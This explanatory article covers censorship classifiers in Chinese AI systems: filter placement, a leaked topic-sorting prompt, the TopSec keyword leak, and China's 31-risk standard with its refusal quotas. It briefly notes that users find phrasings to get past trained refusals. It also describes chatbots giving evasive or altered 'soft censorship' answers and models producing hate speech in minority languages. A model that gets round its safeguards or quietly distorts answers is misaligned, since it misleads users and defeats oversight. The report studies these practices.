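# Automated content classification for censorship in language models, and the categories it uses

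## What is a censorship classifier?

A censorship classifier is a computer model that assigns a text to one or more categories so that a company or an official can block, delete, report or allow it under government rules. The text may be a social media post, a question to a chatbot, the chatbot's answer, or a web page that a developer wants to use as training data. Developers now build some of these classifiers from large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and DeepSeek. The best documented examples come from China.

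A censorship classifier is an ordinary classification model used to enforce censorship rules. China's national standard for chatbots and similar services, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), defines a classification model as a machine learning model that "outputs one or more categories to which the input belongs". Spam filters also fit this definition, but they apply different rules.

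### From a post to a decision

Take an invented post: "Third night with no bed at the county hospital, but the new government offices have marble floors."

Before software can classify a post, somebody has to write a taxonomy, the list of categories the classifier can output, with a definition for each. Suppose the platform's taxonomy has four categories: criticism of local government, public health, advertising and sport. The classifier takes the post and returns a score for each category, a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the model's confidence. In this example, the post scores 0.72 for criticism of local government, 0.64 for public health, 0.02 for advertising and 0.01 for sport. The scores add up to more than 1 because a post can belong to several categories at once.

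The platform has also set a threshold, the score above which it flags a text. It flags the post if the threshold for criticism of local government is 0.70, but not if it is 0.80. The platform also chooses what to do with a flagged post. It might delete the post, show it to fewer people or put it in a queue for a human reviewer.

The classifier learns to assign scores from training examples, each labeled with the category that the developer treats as correct. If annotators label a thousand complaints like this one only as "public health", the next version of the classifier will tend to give such complaints a low score for criticism of local government. This changes the policy even if the taxonomy and the threshold stay the same.

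OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation for a free service that screens text and images, lists 13 categories and shows the result for one frame of a war film. The service flags the frame for violence, with a score of 0.86, but not for graphic violence, with a score of 0.38. Developers can also add their own thresholds. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *openai moderation* describes a wrapper that rejects a text if OpenAI flags it or if its highest category score exceeds a threshold. A score means little apart from the model that produced it, and OpenAI warns developers that their score-based rules may need recalibrating as it upgrades the model.

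### Counting the errors

A classifier can go wrong in two directions. It can flag a text that doesn't belong to the target category, which is a false positive, or it can miss one that does. Precision and recall measure the two kinds of error, and the base rate describes the stream of texts the classifier has to deal with:

- precision = texts rightly flagged ÷ all texts flagged
- recall = texts rightly flagged ÷ all texts that belong to the category
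- base rate = all texts that belong to the category ÷ all texts

Raising the threshold usually improves precision but lowers recall. The base rate, the share of posts that belong to the target category, matters just as much and is easier to overlook. On a platform with a million posts a day, 1,000 of which belong to the category, a classifier with 90% recall finds 900 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000 posts, it produces 9,990 false positives. Its precision is then 900 ÷ 10,890, or about 8%, which means about eleven of every twelve flags are mistakes. If one post in ten belonged to the category, the same classifier's precision would be about 91%. A test set with a high proportion of sensitive examples will therefore make a classifier look far more precise than it would be on live traffic.

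All of these figures measure agreement with somebody's labels. A classifier with perfect precision and recall against a censor's labels would reproduce the censor's decisions exactly, but the figures don't measure whether anyone should have censored the posts.

### Censorship and moderation

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu define censorship as "government-mandated content restrictions implemented by companies under regulatory compulsion". Chinese companies are responsible for monitoring and removing content on their own platforms, so no official needs to see the hospital post. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, monitors the companies and can fine them or shut them down. Political scientists call this arrangement delegated enforcement.

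The delegation extends to the classifiers. Pan and Xu write that the regulator ran a campaign against AI abuse from April to July 2025, then reported that firms including 360, a Chinese security company, had "optimized their semantic recognition models" to block politically sensitive and pornographic content more accurately.

Content moderation is a wider term that covers any sorting or removal of content under a platform's or developer's rules, whoever wrote them. OpenAI chose the categories in its own tool, and it advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy rather than as automatic blocking decisions. A developer who finds the harassment category too strict can ignore it, but a Chinese platform cannot ignore a category that the regulator requires, even if the software and the scores are identical.

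The distinction is not always clear. Read literally, Pan and Xu's definition would also cover the removal of child sexual abuse material wherever the law demands it, so calling a restriction censorship in this sense doesn't settle whether it is a good one. An outsider also often can't tell which kind of rule is being applied. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) examines this problem in chatbots, where a refusal meant to protect the user can look much like one meant to protect a government, and notes that researchers lack systematic methods for telling them apart.

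### Keyword lists, classifiers and trained-in refusals

The oldest of the three main ways to control content is the keyword list, which blocks any text containing a listed word or combination of words. It uses no score or training, and it always gives the same result for the same text. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, trace the method through two decades of research. Studies from 2006 and 2007 examined how the Great Firewall, China's national filtering system, cut web connections when it detected sensitive keywords. Work published in 2011 found keyword filtering in TOM-Skype, the main version of Skype in China. By 2016, researchers had shown that combinations of words could trigger blocking on the messaging app WeChat even when the individual words did not.

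Word lists take little computing power and are quick to update, but they can't account for meaning. The hospital post contains no word that a censor would normally list. Adding "county hospital" would block it, but would also block harmless posts, such as questions about the hospital's visiting hours. Writers can also switch to a euphemism that nobody has listed yet. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, cites Chinese engineers who compared the work to a game of Whac-a-Mole, in which human trainers must keep guessing the next allegory.

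A separate classifier can catch the hospital post because it has learned from examples of complaints and doesn't depend on particular strings. It handles paraphrase and can distinguish a complaint from a question about visiting hours. However, its errors are statistical and harder to explain, and somebody has to choose a threshold. It is also less reliable when the meaning depends on context outside the text. Ryan and colleagues list satire, coded speech, shifting political sensitivities and content in minority languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan among the things that Chinese companies still leave to human reviewers. Shifting sensitivities may be the hardest, since a name that was harmless when the annotators did their work can be censored a week later.

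Trained-in refusal exists only in chatbots. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then to follow instructions, and then reward it for answering in the ways they prefer, which can include declining certain questions. This behaviour is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so it remains when someone else runs the model. Ryan and colleagues saw Chinese models refuse to describe sensitive images even through providers based in the United States, which is good evidence that filters on Chinese servers aren't the whole explanation. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) cites an earlier study, R1dacted, that traced censorship in the model DeepSeek-R1 to its weights. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the behaviour also carries over to models distilled from R1,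 meaning models trained to imitate it.

A trained model can also change the answer, which a filter can't do. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* borrows a distinction between "hard" censorship, a complete refusal, and "soft" censorship, an evasive or deflecting reply. Soft censorship is easy to overlook. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that only 12 of 646 sensitive topics drew an error or an empty reply from DeepSeek, while many answers showed signs of altered content. Soft censorship is also harder to prove. Pan and Xu report a Chinese model that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. They count completely inaccurate answers as a signal of censorship, but language models invent facts about all sorts of people, so one such answer proves little, and the main evidence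 has to come from comparison with other models.

Trained-in refusal is unreliable because a language model's output varies from one run to the next and users keep finding phrasings that get around its training. It also works better in some languages than in others. *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) reports that models would still write hate speech on request in Kazakh and Mongolian. Ablove and colleagues argue that a company facing strict legal penalties can't rely on training alone and has to add external filters, either keyword lists or classifiers. Developers elsewhere combine defences in a similar way for safety. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, which summarises the International AI Safety Report, describes models trained to refuse harmful prompts, with further filters on their inputs and outputs.

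### Where a classifier can act

Filtering can begin with the training data, before the language model exists. The 2025 standard requires developers to filter all training data, and it names keywords, classification models and manual spot checks as methods. A draft of a companion standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), listed much the same methods. A model can't easily reproduce material that wasn't in its training data. But Ablove and colleagues consider it effectively impossible to remove everything objectionable from data on this scale, and a model can still make up forbidden content by accident.

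Once the chatbot is running, a filter can check the user's question before the model starts to answer. In March 2025, Ablove and colleagues looked for such filters in five Chinese chatbots by decrypting the traffic between the chatbots and their own browsers. They tested Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen, and found blocking at the input, at the output and, in three of the services, around the web search in between. Every question blocked at the input contained a combination of keywords that triggered the filter by itself. A keyword list behaves this way, so a chatbot's filter is not necessarily a language-model classifier.

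Checking the output is harder, because an innocent question can have a sensitive answer. When the researchers asked Qwen who leads China, the server sent an ordinary reply naming Xi Jinping, but the screen showed a content security warning instead. Chatbots usually display an answer while they are still generating it, so the check may come too late. AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) records a test in which nine models, four of them Chinese, were asked about feminism in China. Twice, text appeared on the screen and then vanished. OpenAI's moderation service returns its scores only once the full output is available, so a developer who wants to check an answer before showing any of it has to make the user wait.

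The fourth place is the platform, where the classifier scans what people post. Ryan and colleagues describe a product that the search company Baidu sells to other firms. It screens text, images, audio, video and live streams, and uses probability thresholds to block, throttle or queue items. Human reviewers judge the borderline cases, and their decisions are used to train the classifier further. Tencent, the owner of WeChat, sells comparable tools, including one that can check nicknames and group chats on workplace messaging systems.

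Censorship classifiers grew out of manual work, which the news site Global Voices describes as armies of human censors combing through posts for sensitive keywords and deleting them by hand. ChinaFile's *‘Survival Comes First’* (2025) puts the number of online content moderators in China in the tens of thousands and growing. In job advertisements that Ryan and colleagues collected in 2025, entry-level reviewers' duties include helping to improve the automated systems as well as applying the rules. Language models have therefore supplemented keyword lists and human reviewers more than replaced them. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the models could make censorship more efficient and granular, since a model trained on written instructions can sort posts by subject and meaning. Xiao was commenting on a leaked dataset of unknown origin,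 with about 133,000 records, that contains such instructions.

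## What does the leaked Chinese dataset contain, and what does it prove?

The leaked dataset contains about 133,000 records, each pairing a Chinese text, usually an article, with instructions for a language model to sort it by topic. It is good evidence that somebody used a language model to sort Chinese news and commentary for public opinion monitoring, which means tracking online discussion for officials and companies. It doesn't establish who did this, or whether anyone deleted an article because of the result.

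Marc Hofer, a security researcher who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found the records in an unsecured database on a Baidu server. The database used Elasticsearch, software for storing and searching large collections of text. The articles in it date from roughly February to December 2024. Hofer shared a sample with reporters, and TechCrunch published *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* in March 2025. The China Media Project, a research group that follows the Chinese press and internet, published its own analysis of a small portion of the data the same month.

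The leak's reported size seems too large for its reported number of records. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) gives a size of 300 GB for 133,000 items, or about 2.3 megabytes each. A Chinese character takes three bytes in the most common encoding, so 2.3 megabytes would hold some 750,000 characters. An article and a page or two of instructions should need less than a hundredth of that. Either the records include a lot of other material, such as images, or the server held far more than the 133,000 records. General claims about the leak therefore deserve some caution, especially since TechCrunch illustrated it with ten items that its reporter picked as representative.

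### One record, taken apart

Every record repeats the same prompt, the written instruction given to a language model. It opens with a role for the model, "As a meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management". The model must read the whole article and decide which category it belongs to. The stated purpose is "to filter the information for use in public opinion monitoring services".

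A taxonomy of 38 categories, with descriptions, comes next. Many are harmless, such as "culture" and "sports". Three are marked "highest priority": social developments, current affairs and information about the military. The description of social developments covers "social problems, livelihood contradictions, emergencies", so the invented post about the county hospital with no beds would probably belong there.

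The model returns its answer in JSON, a text format that software can read directly. An answer might look like {"category": "social developments"}, though the field name here is invented. When the China Media Project gave the prompt and an article to Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, the chatbot returned one of the listed categories in JSON.

The model picks a category, whereas the classifier in the hospital example gave every category a score, so the operator has no threshold to adjust. The answer that the China Media Project describes also contains no instruction to delete or allow anything. Anything that happened to an article after the model labelled it happened in another system.

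The published accounts disagree about the wording of the categories. TechCrunch reports that the prompt explicitly covers political satire, including historical analogies that make a point about "current political figures", and anything related to "Taiwan politics". According to the China Media Project, Taiwan's political situation is the only explicit example in all 38 categories. Both accounts can't be exactly right if they describe the same text. The China Media Project's own quotation about livelihood contradictions and emergencies counts against its claim, since those would ordinarily be considered examples. The China Media Project may have meant that Taiwan is the only specific political issue on the list, which would fit TechCrunch's account. The database could also have held more than one version of the prompt.

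The disagreement about satire matters because a company that only wanted to sort news by subject would have little reason to single out satire, which is a way of writing about a subject. If TechCrunch is right, the author of the prompt was also interested in how people criticise their leaders.

TechCrunch also counted more than 15,000 mentions of "Taiwan" in the data. The count is less informative than it appears, because Taiwan comes up constantly in Chinese news and one article can mention it dozens of times. It is also oddly low. If all 133,000 records repeat a prompt that contains the word, a complete search should have found at least 133,000 mentions. TechCrunch probably searched only the articles or a sample.

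### What the articles are about

Some of the articles are of a kind that Chinese censors are known to remove. In one that TechCrunch describes, a business owner complains that corrupt local police are extorting money from entrepreneurs. Another is a lament about run-down rural towns where only old people and children remain. The dataset also includes commentary on Taiwan's military capabilities and an anecdote about how fleeting power is, built around the idiom "When the tree falls, the monkeys scatter".

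Other items in the dataset are much less likely targets for censorship. The China Media Project found announcements from official state media alongside sensational opinion pieces from "self-media" accounts, the Chinese term for independent publishers on social platforms. One item was a bulletin about goodwill between Indian and Chinese soldiers on their Himalayan border, which was part of a state media campaign to improve relations. TechCrunch's ten items include a news report that the Communist Party had expelled a local official for corruption and for believing in "superstitions" instead of Marxism. Other stories were about a doctor imprisoned for fraudulent diagnoses and a headhunter who had illegally obtained the personal information of at least 12,000 people.

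"Highest priority" more plausibly means "review first" than "delete". The border bulletin belongs in a top-priority category because it is military news, but the state wanted people to read it. The China Media Project also noticed that the model seemed to classify articles only by subject, regardless of whether they were accurate or came from a reliable source. A censor might need articles sorted this way, but so might an official who wants a morning summary of the news.

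Articles about officials sentenced for corruption appeared under both social developments and current affairs. A corruption case plausibly fits both, so a model that has to choose one category per article will label such articles inconsistently. The inconsistency may not have mattered to the operator, because both categories have the same priority. It would matter a lot if a developer sent social stories to one department and political stories to another, or used the labels to train another classifier.

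### The public opinion monitoring business

Companies in many countries pay to monitor what people say about them online, but in China much of the demand comes from the government. The China Media Project traces the industry to June 2007, when parents searching for their missing children exposed a brick kiln complex in Shanxi province whose operators had held more than 400 migrant workers, some of them children, in slave-like conditions. The outrage spread online faster than officials could contain it. By 2008 state media, technology companies and universities were setting up centres to spot such stories early. Their analysts looked for anything that might threaten their clients, who were often provincial or local governments and sometimes consumer brands. In 2013 the newspaper *Southern Weekly* reported that local governments made up 57% of the clients. Revenue from this work at People's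 Daily Online, a branch of the Communist Party's main newspaper, was about to pass 100 million yuan, or 16 million dollars.

The market grew again after 2016, when a central directive made government units at every level responsible for responding promptly to "public opinion incidents". *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) explains that the party treats an incident that gets out of control as a failure of governance, which can end the careers of the officials involved. Propaganda departments and police bureaus buy monitoring services, and so do universities, courts, tax bureaus and hospitals.

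No single company dominates. Procurement records show that government agencies hire many vendors, often local ones. A large share are offshoots of state media organisations or have ties to them, and others grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. GoLaxy, one of the academy's offshoots, was already selling a monitoring system in 2009 and used the previous year's Sanlu milk powder scandal as an example in its advertising.

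These firms must first sort large numbers of articles. Ryan and colleagues describe the products of Eefung, a Changsha company founded in 2010. One follows news outlets and web portals in real time, another watches social networks and issues early warnings, and a third helps analysts write reports, more than ten times faster according to the company. A model that reads every incoming article and labels it "military" or "social developments" would be useful in all three. Ohlberg writes that GoLaxy and other firms already advertise that DeepSeek's models have made their monitoring more effective, although vendors have an incentive to make such claims.

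The services often go beyond monitoring. According to Ohlberg, Chinese firms also offer censorship and the management of online commentators, who flood a discussion to steer it or distract from it. Ryan and colleagues point out that the party prefers to call the work required by censorship law "public-opinion management" and doesn't officially call it censorship. The term covers monitoring discussions, tracking emerging issues and responding to them by removing posts, promoting approved accounts or joining the conversation.

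Ryan and colleagues report that a laboratory at Minzu University of China, in Beijing, collects, classifies and clusters online material from Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean regions. The laboratory has been unusually open about its ultimate aim, which it describes as a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that combines monitoring, early warning and decision-making. So the phrase "public opinion monitoring services" in the leaked prompt could refer to anything from a daily news digest to the first stage of a system for suppressing posts.

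### A censorship system or a topic sorter?

TechCrunch describes the dataset as part of a system that automatically flags content the Chinese government considers sensitive. According to the article, the system is mainly a tool for censoring Chinese people online but could also help tighten censorship in Chinese chatbots. Xiao Qiang, who examined the data, called it "clear evidence" that the government or its affiliates want to use language models to improve repression.

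Michael Caster of Article 19, a human rights organisation, drew a similar conclusion from the statement that the dataset is for "public opinion work". He said that the Cyberspace Administration of China oversees such work and that the term typically refers to censorship and propaganda. However, this argument may depend on a translation. The China Media Project translates the purpose as "public opinion monitoring services" and says the general Chinese name for these services is *yuqing yewu* (*yewu* means business or professional work). The party's own term for guiding public opinion, *yulun gongzuo*, is also translated as "public opinion work". If the prompt contains the commercial term, the phrase indicates which industry the author worked in, but it is weaker evidence that a regulator was involved.

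The China Media Project thinks the dataset comes from a system for sorting articles by subject, but says the system's exact purpose is unclear. It couldn't determine whether a company devised the categories itself or a regulator imposed them, and it found no official regulations that used the same three priority categories. It still expects systems of this kind to help the authorities identify and neutralise threatening stories before they spread.

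The Chinese embassy in Washington told TechCrunch that it objects to "groundless attacks and slanders" on China, and that Beijing takes the ethical development of AI seriously. The part of the reply that TechCrunch published doesn't address whether the dataset is genuine or who made it.

Topic sorting is the better description of the records themselves. The model outputs a category, the top-priority material includes news that the state was promoting, and the purpose stated in the prompt is monitoring. But the priorities look like a government's. A soft drinks company has no reason to put military news at the top of its list, as the China Media Project observes in more general terms. A social media platform might, because it must follow the state's rules on military content, but its classifier would then be serving censorship.

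TechCrunch cites a February 2025 OpenAI report about an unidentified actor, probably operating from China. The actor used generative AI to monitor social media conversations, particularly calls for human rights protests against China, and forward them to the Chinese government. This makes it more plausible that the leaked classifier had a similar purpose, but it's evidence about a different system.

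### Builder, model and use

The database was on a Baidu server, but this is weak evidence that Baidu was the source. Baidu rents out servers, and as TechCrunch notes, all kinds of organisations store their data with such providers. Many firms sell public opinion monitoring in China, and the server's location rules out few of them. The China Media Project is inconsistent about the source. It writes that it could not confirm it was Baidu, but later refers to "Baidu's dataset" and takes it as a strong sign that Baidu is automating the work of human reviewers.

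The identity of the model, which TechCrunch calls "unnamed", is just as uncertain. The China Media Project found that the prompt works on Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, but it would presumably work on most capable language models, since sorting an article into one of 38 described categories is not difficult for them.

It is also unclear whether the records are training data for a new model or a log of requests to an existing one. TechCrunch's article calls them training data in one place and examples for a model to evaluate in another. The best clue is a reference to "prompt tokens" in the snippet that TechCrunch published. A token is a chunk of text, often a word or part of one. Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, so their software sends back a count of prompt tokens with each answer. A human annotator writing training examples would have no use for that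 count, which suggests that somebody had already sent these articles to a model and stored its responses.

The stored answers could still have become training data later. Developers often use a large model's answers to train a smaller one that is cheaper to run. The China Media Project mentions a report by the state broadcaster CCTV that machines now do about 60% of data labelling in China. The role in the prompt, "data annotator", fits this explanation, since annotators produce labels for training. The role could also just be a way to tell the model to be careful. Xiao's remark about efficiency concerned what a model "trained on such instructions" would do, and neither TechCrunch nor the China Media Project identifies such a model.

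The evidence on deletions is the weakest. The China Media Project looked up some of the articles and found that at least two had disappeared from the web. One argued that the United States was reconsidering its use of Taiwan "as a tool to try and suppress China", and the other called the region around North Korea a "powder keg". Both cover subjects marked as top priority in the prompt. But articles from small publishers disappear for many reasons. The author may take one down, or a platform may remove it after a complaint or because of a keyword. Connecting the deletions to the classifier would require showing at least that top-priority articles disappeared more often than sports articles from the same publishers, and soon after the model labelled them. Even then, a censor working independently of the classifier might have objected to the same subjects.

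### The TopSec leak

A month before the news about the dataset, researchers at the American security company SentinelOne described a leak from TopSec, a Chinese cybersecurity firm. Nothing in the published accounts connects it to the database that Hofer found. The TopSec files concern keyword monitoring, the older method, but unlike the dataset, they identify a company and its probable customers.

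SentinelLABS's *Censorship as a Service* draws on a file with more than 7,000 lines of code and TopSec employees' work logs. The company's website monitoring service mostly dealt with ordinary website security, but censorship was one of its features. It produced several kinds of alert, including one called "WebSensitive", which SentinelLABS thinks was likely triggered by words related to political criticism, violence or pornography. In one four-hour period on 12 June 2024, the service logged 553 events, of which 348 concerned hidden links, 149 concerned tampering with web pages and 56 were "WebSensitive" alerts.

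The organisations in the files range from the Shanghai branch of the party's anti-corruption watchdog to a rural bank and Petkit, a pet products company. SentinelLABS describes them as likely customers of TopSec or otherwise associated with it. It suggests that companies may use the alerts to delete posts or warn users, and that government bodies may use them to check their own websites or search more widely. The Washington Times (2025) states as fact that Chinese officials would use the alerts to delete content and restrict access, which is a stronger claim than SentinelLABS made.

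One entry in the logs also suggests how many false alarms such a service can produce. Under the name of a monitoring project for the police in Shanghai's Pudong district, it lists 883 grouped events, of which 129 were valid, 672 were invalid and 82 were apparently still waiting for a decision. If "valid" means that a reviewer confirmed the alert, the precision was 129 of the 801 decided events, or about 16%. The count combines sensitive-word alerts with other types, so it doesn't measure how well the keyword list worked. According to the same entry, TopSec's volume of events was about the same as its competitors'. Public documents show that TopSec didn't win the contract, so the log is better evidence of what the police wanted to buy than of what TopSec did for them.

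A task list in the leaked files told TopSec employees to check the sensitive-word alerts from 7 to 8 a.m. on the 14th of an unnamed month, and to send details of the previous day's valid events to a particular person. SentinelLABS infers from the surrounding entries that the month was September 2023. On 14 September, the Shanghai agency that supervises state-owned companies announced that its head, Bai Tinghui, was under investigation for corruption. SentinelLABS found that someone with the recipient's name had worked in police network security in Shanghai before moving to that agency. It concludes, with moderate confidence, that TopSec was monitoring the reaction to political events in the city. But the agency had announced the investigation on its own WeChat account and newspapers had reported it, so the censors were not hiding the news itself. SentinelLABS doesn't know what the alerts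 contained.

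## How does China define and justify the categories?

The 2025 standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation lists 31 risks that developers of chatbots and similar services must look for in training data and answers. They range from inciting subversion to disclosing trade secrets. Each risk describes something wrong with a text, unlike the 38 categories in the leaked prompt, which are topics. The standard names the risks without defining them, so each company has to write its own criteria. The government justifies its content rules as protection for national security, the public interest and individual rights. Critics say some of the terms are vague enough to cover almost any criticism.

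### From online posts to chatbots

Most of the list is older than ChatGPT. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents* (2019) took effect on 1 March 2020 and apply to anything that people or companies publish online. They name 11 types of illegal content and nine types of "adverse" content (also translated as "unhealthy"), and each list ends with a catch-all. The illegal types include content that subverts state power, harms "the honor or interests of the State", insults heroes and martyrs, or spreads rumours and disturbs the social order. The adverse types include misleading headlines, gossip, sexual innuendo and "improperly commenting on natural disasters".

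Platforms may not carry illegal content at all. They must try to prevent unhealthy content and keep it out of prominent places such as home pages and trending lists. If they find either kind, they must act immediately, keep a record and report it to the authorities.

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) brought similar rules to chatbots in August 2023. The five numbered paragraphs of Article 4 correspond to the five groups in the later list of 31 risks. The measures cover only services offered to the public, so a company that uses a model internally is exempt. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the problem (for example, by training the model further), and report it.

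In February 2024, National Technical Committee 260, which drafts China's cybersecurity standards, turned the five paragraphs into a numbered list of 31 risks in the technical document TC260-003. The document defined "illegal and unhealthy information" as the 11 illegal and nine unhealthy types from the 2020 provisions, but a note said the term mainly meant the first four groups of the document's own list. In May, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024) kept the 31 risks, dropped the reference to the 2020 types, and changed the list's status from "normative" to "for reference". The final standard, in force since 1 November 2025, kept these changes.

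The old and new lists only partly overlap. Insults to heroes and martyrs, gambling, "feudal superstitions", misleading headlines and gossip appear by name in the 2020 provisions but not among the 31 risks. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* noted a similar partial match in a draft of the requirements.

TC260-003 also told developers to watch for AI that could deceive humans, copy itself or help create biological and chemical weapons. The May 2024 draft removed that passage, as Bit Wise points out in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer for the newsletter ChinaTalk.

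### The 31 risks

The first group covers violations of the "socialist core values", the Communist Party's official list of twelve values, including patriotism and harmony. The table shows what each group contains and the minimum amount of testing material the standard sets for each risk.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Keywords per risk | General test questions per risk | Questions to refuse per risk |
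|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Inciting subversion, promoting terrorism, pornography | 200 | 50 | 20 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, beliefs, gender, age | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets | None | 20 | None |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, unauthorised use of a person's likeness | None | 20 | None |
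| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or unhelpful content in fields such as medicine and finance | None | 20 | None |

Some of the risks are narrow enough that two lawyers who knew the facts would usually agree on whether somebody had disclosed a trade secret or used a person's likeness without permission. These risks can still be hard for a classifier to detect, because the text alone rarely shows whether the information was secret or the person had agreed.

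Some categories are open-ended, such as "harming the national image", undermining "social stability" and "violation of business ethics". A classifier can't find these by looking for a particular kind of statement, because they depend on a judgement about the text's effects or about proper conduct. The standard also combines harming the national image with endangering national security in a single risk, so a leaked military plan and a joke about Chinese tourists could get the same label.

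Four of the five groups end with a catch-all. The broadest is "Other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations", which covers content restricted by any other Chinese law.

Reviewers could classify the invented post about the county hospital and the marble floors differently if a developer found it in its training data. A lenient reviewer would see a complaint about public services and mark no risk. A cautious one could choose harm to the national image, a threat to social stability or, if the claim about the marble floors was false, "false and harmful information".

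The developer has to decide such cases. Under the standard, companies are to establish "operating procedures" and a "basis for differentiation" for recognising all 31 risks, so in effect they write the missing definitions themselves. According to Bit Wise, companies submit their annotation rules, keyword lists and test questions when they apply to launch a service. Regulators can therefore object to a company's interpretation of "national image" without publishing their own interpretation.

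### Keywords and questions to refuse

The standard calls for test questions and classifier coverage for all 31 risks. Only the 17 risks in the core-values and discrimination groups also need a keyword list and a bank of questions that the chatbot must refuse.

The keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries. The minimums in the table add up to only 2,500, so the company can divide the other 7,500 among the risks as it likes. The company must also update the list at least once a week, which lets it add newly sensitive names quickly.

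The bank of questions the chatbot should refuse must contain at least 500 entries and be updated monthly. In an assessment, testers ask the chatbot at least 300 of these questions, and it must refuse at least 95% of them.

Bit Wise concludes from this extra testing that political censorship is the draft standard's "bottom line". The draft requires twice as many keywords for each core-values risk as for each type of discrimination, which gives that view some support. But the core-values group also includes terrorism, violence and pornography, so a company that reported how much content it had blocked in this group would reveal little about how much of it was political.

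A service must also use keywords, classifiers or other means to check what users type, and suspend those who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy information. TC260-003 set the limit at three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets each company choose its own limit, which it must announce.

### Classifiers and pass marks

The standard's one-sentence clause on building classifiers says that companies generally use them to filter training data and assess generated content, and that the classifiers cover all 31 risks. It sets no minimum accuracy, precision or recall for the classifiers, although the standard does set pass marks for the training data and the chatbot.

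Before collecting training data, a developer must take a random sample from each source, such as a website or a public dataset, and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy. The developer repeats the check after collecting the data and then filters all of it. In the final assessment, people examine at least 4,000 random items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be free of listed risks. Software examines at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass.

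To check a model's outputs, testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks, both when people judge them and when software does. The standard defines model-generated content as the model's output before any further processing, so a company shouldn't be able to pass by putting an external filter on a model that gives forbidden answers.

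A classifier that misses more risks makes the software checks easier to pass. Suppose that 18% of a chatbot's answers contain a listed risk, and that the company's classifier catches half of these and raises no false alarms. It will flag 9% of the answers, and the chatbot will pass with 91%. Careful human reviewers would give the same chatbot 82%, and it would clearly fail. The problem is more serious for training data if a developer uses the same classifier to filter the data and then to check it, because the classifier has already removed whatever it can recognise. The clauses on these checks don't require a second classifier, so the human checks have to catch what the software misses.

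The pass marks also apply to all the risks combined. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50, or 2.5%, on inciting subversion. A chatbot could answer all 50 unacceptably and still comfortably pass the output test if it did well on the rest. The refusal test has a similar gap. The 20 questions required for one risk make up only 4% of a bank of 500, and a chatbot can fail to refuse 5% of the bank and still pass.

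A company is unlikely to get away with this, because the authorities also test models themselves before launch, according to Bit Wise. The company's own tests are also fairly lenient. They use single questions and answers, and Bit Wise notes that the draft didn't require testers to try to trick the model into giving a forbidden answer.

### Questions a chatbot must answer

A chatbot could most easily pass the refusal test by refusing every question that mentions politics, so the standard also requires a bank of at least 500 questions that the chatbot should not refuse. They cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, along with gender, age, occupation and health. The chatbot may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of at least 300 of these questions.

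The two refusal tests are the closest the standard comes to an accuracy requirement. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and, as a check on overblocking, no more than 5% of those it should answer. Both figures apply to the chatbot's own behaviour, so they don't show how accurate a separate classifier is.

The test counts only refusals, so a chatbot can pass by answering a question about the political system with official slogans, or by changing the subject politely enough that testers don't count the reply as a refusal. A developer whose chatbot must pass both tests has a reason to prefer soft censorship to outright refusal.

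The standard also has an exception for specialised services. The developer of a medical chatbot, for example, can leave history out of the bank of questions the chatbot must answer, but then has to add it to the bank of questions to refuse. The chatbot could refuse to discuss the Tang dynasty and still comply.

### Who wrote the standard, and whether companies must follow it

The 2025 standard names 41 drafting organisations. They include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, several leading universities, the national computer emergency response centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. TopSec, the security company whose files leaked in 2025, is also on the list.

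DeepSeek's presence among the final standard's drafters is weak evidence that it shaped the categories. The standard doesn't show which organisation wrote which part, and all 31 risks were already in TC260-003, whose drafters didn't include DeepSeek. Being a drafter also didn't guarantee a company the rules it wanted. Bit Wise quotes an April 2024 article in which Alibaba asked for lighter control of training data and more reliance on restricting outputs, but the final standard kept TC260-003's 5% limit on illegal and unhealthy content in a data source.

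The standard is formally voluntary. The "T" in its number, GB/T 45654-2025, marks it as a recommended standard, and the list of risks and the assessment methods are in appendices labelled "for reference". But the main text requires at least 90% of a model's output to be free of the 31 risks on that list.

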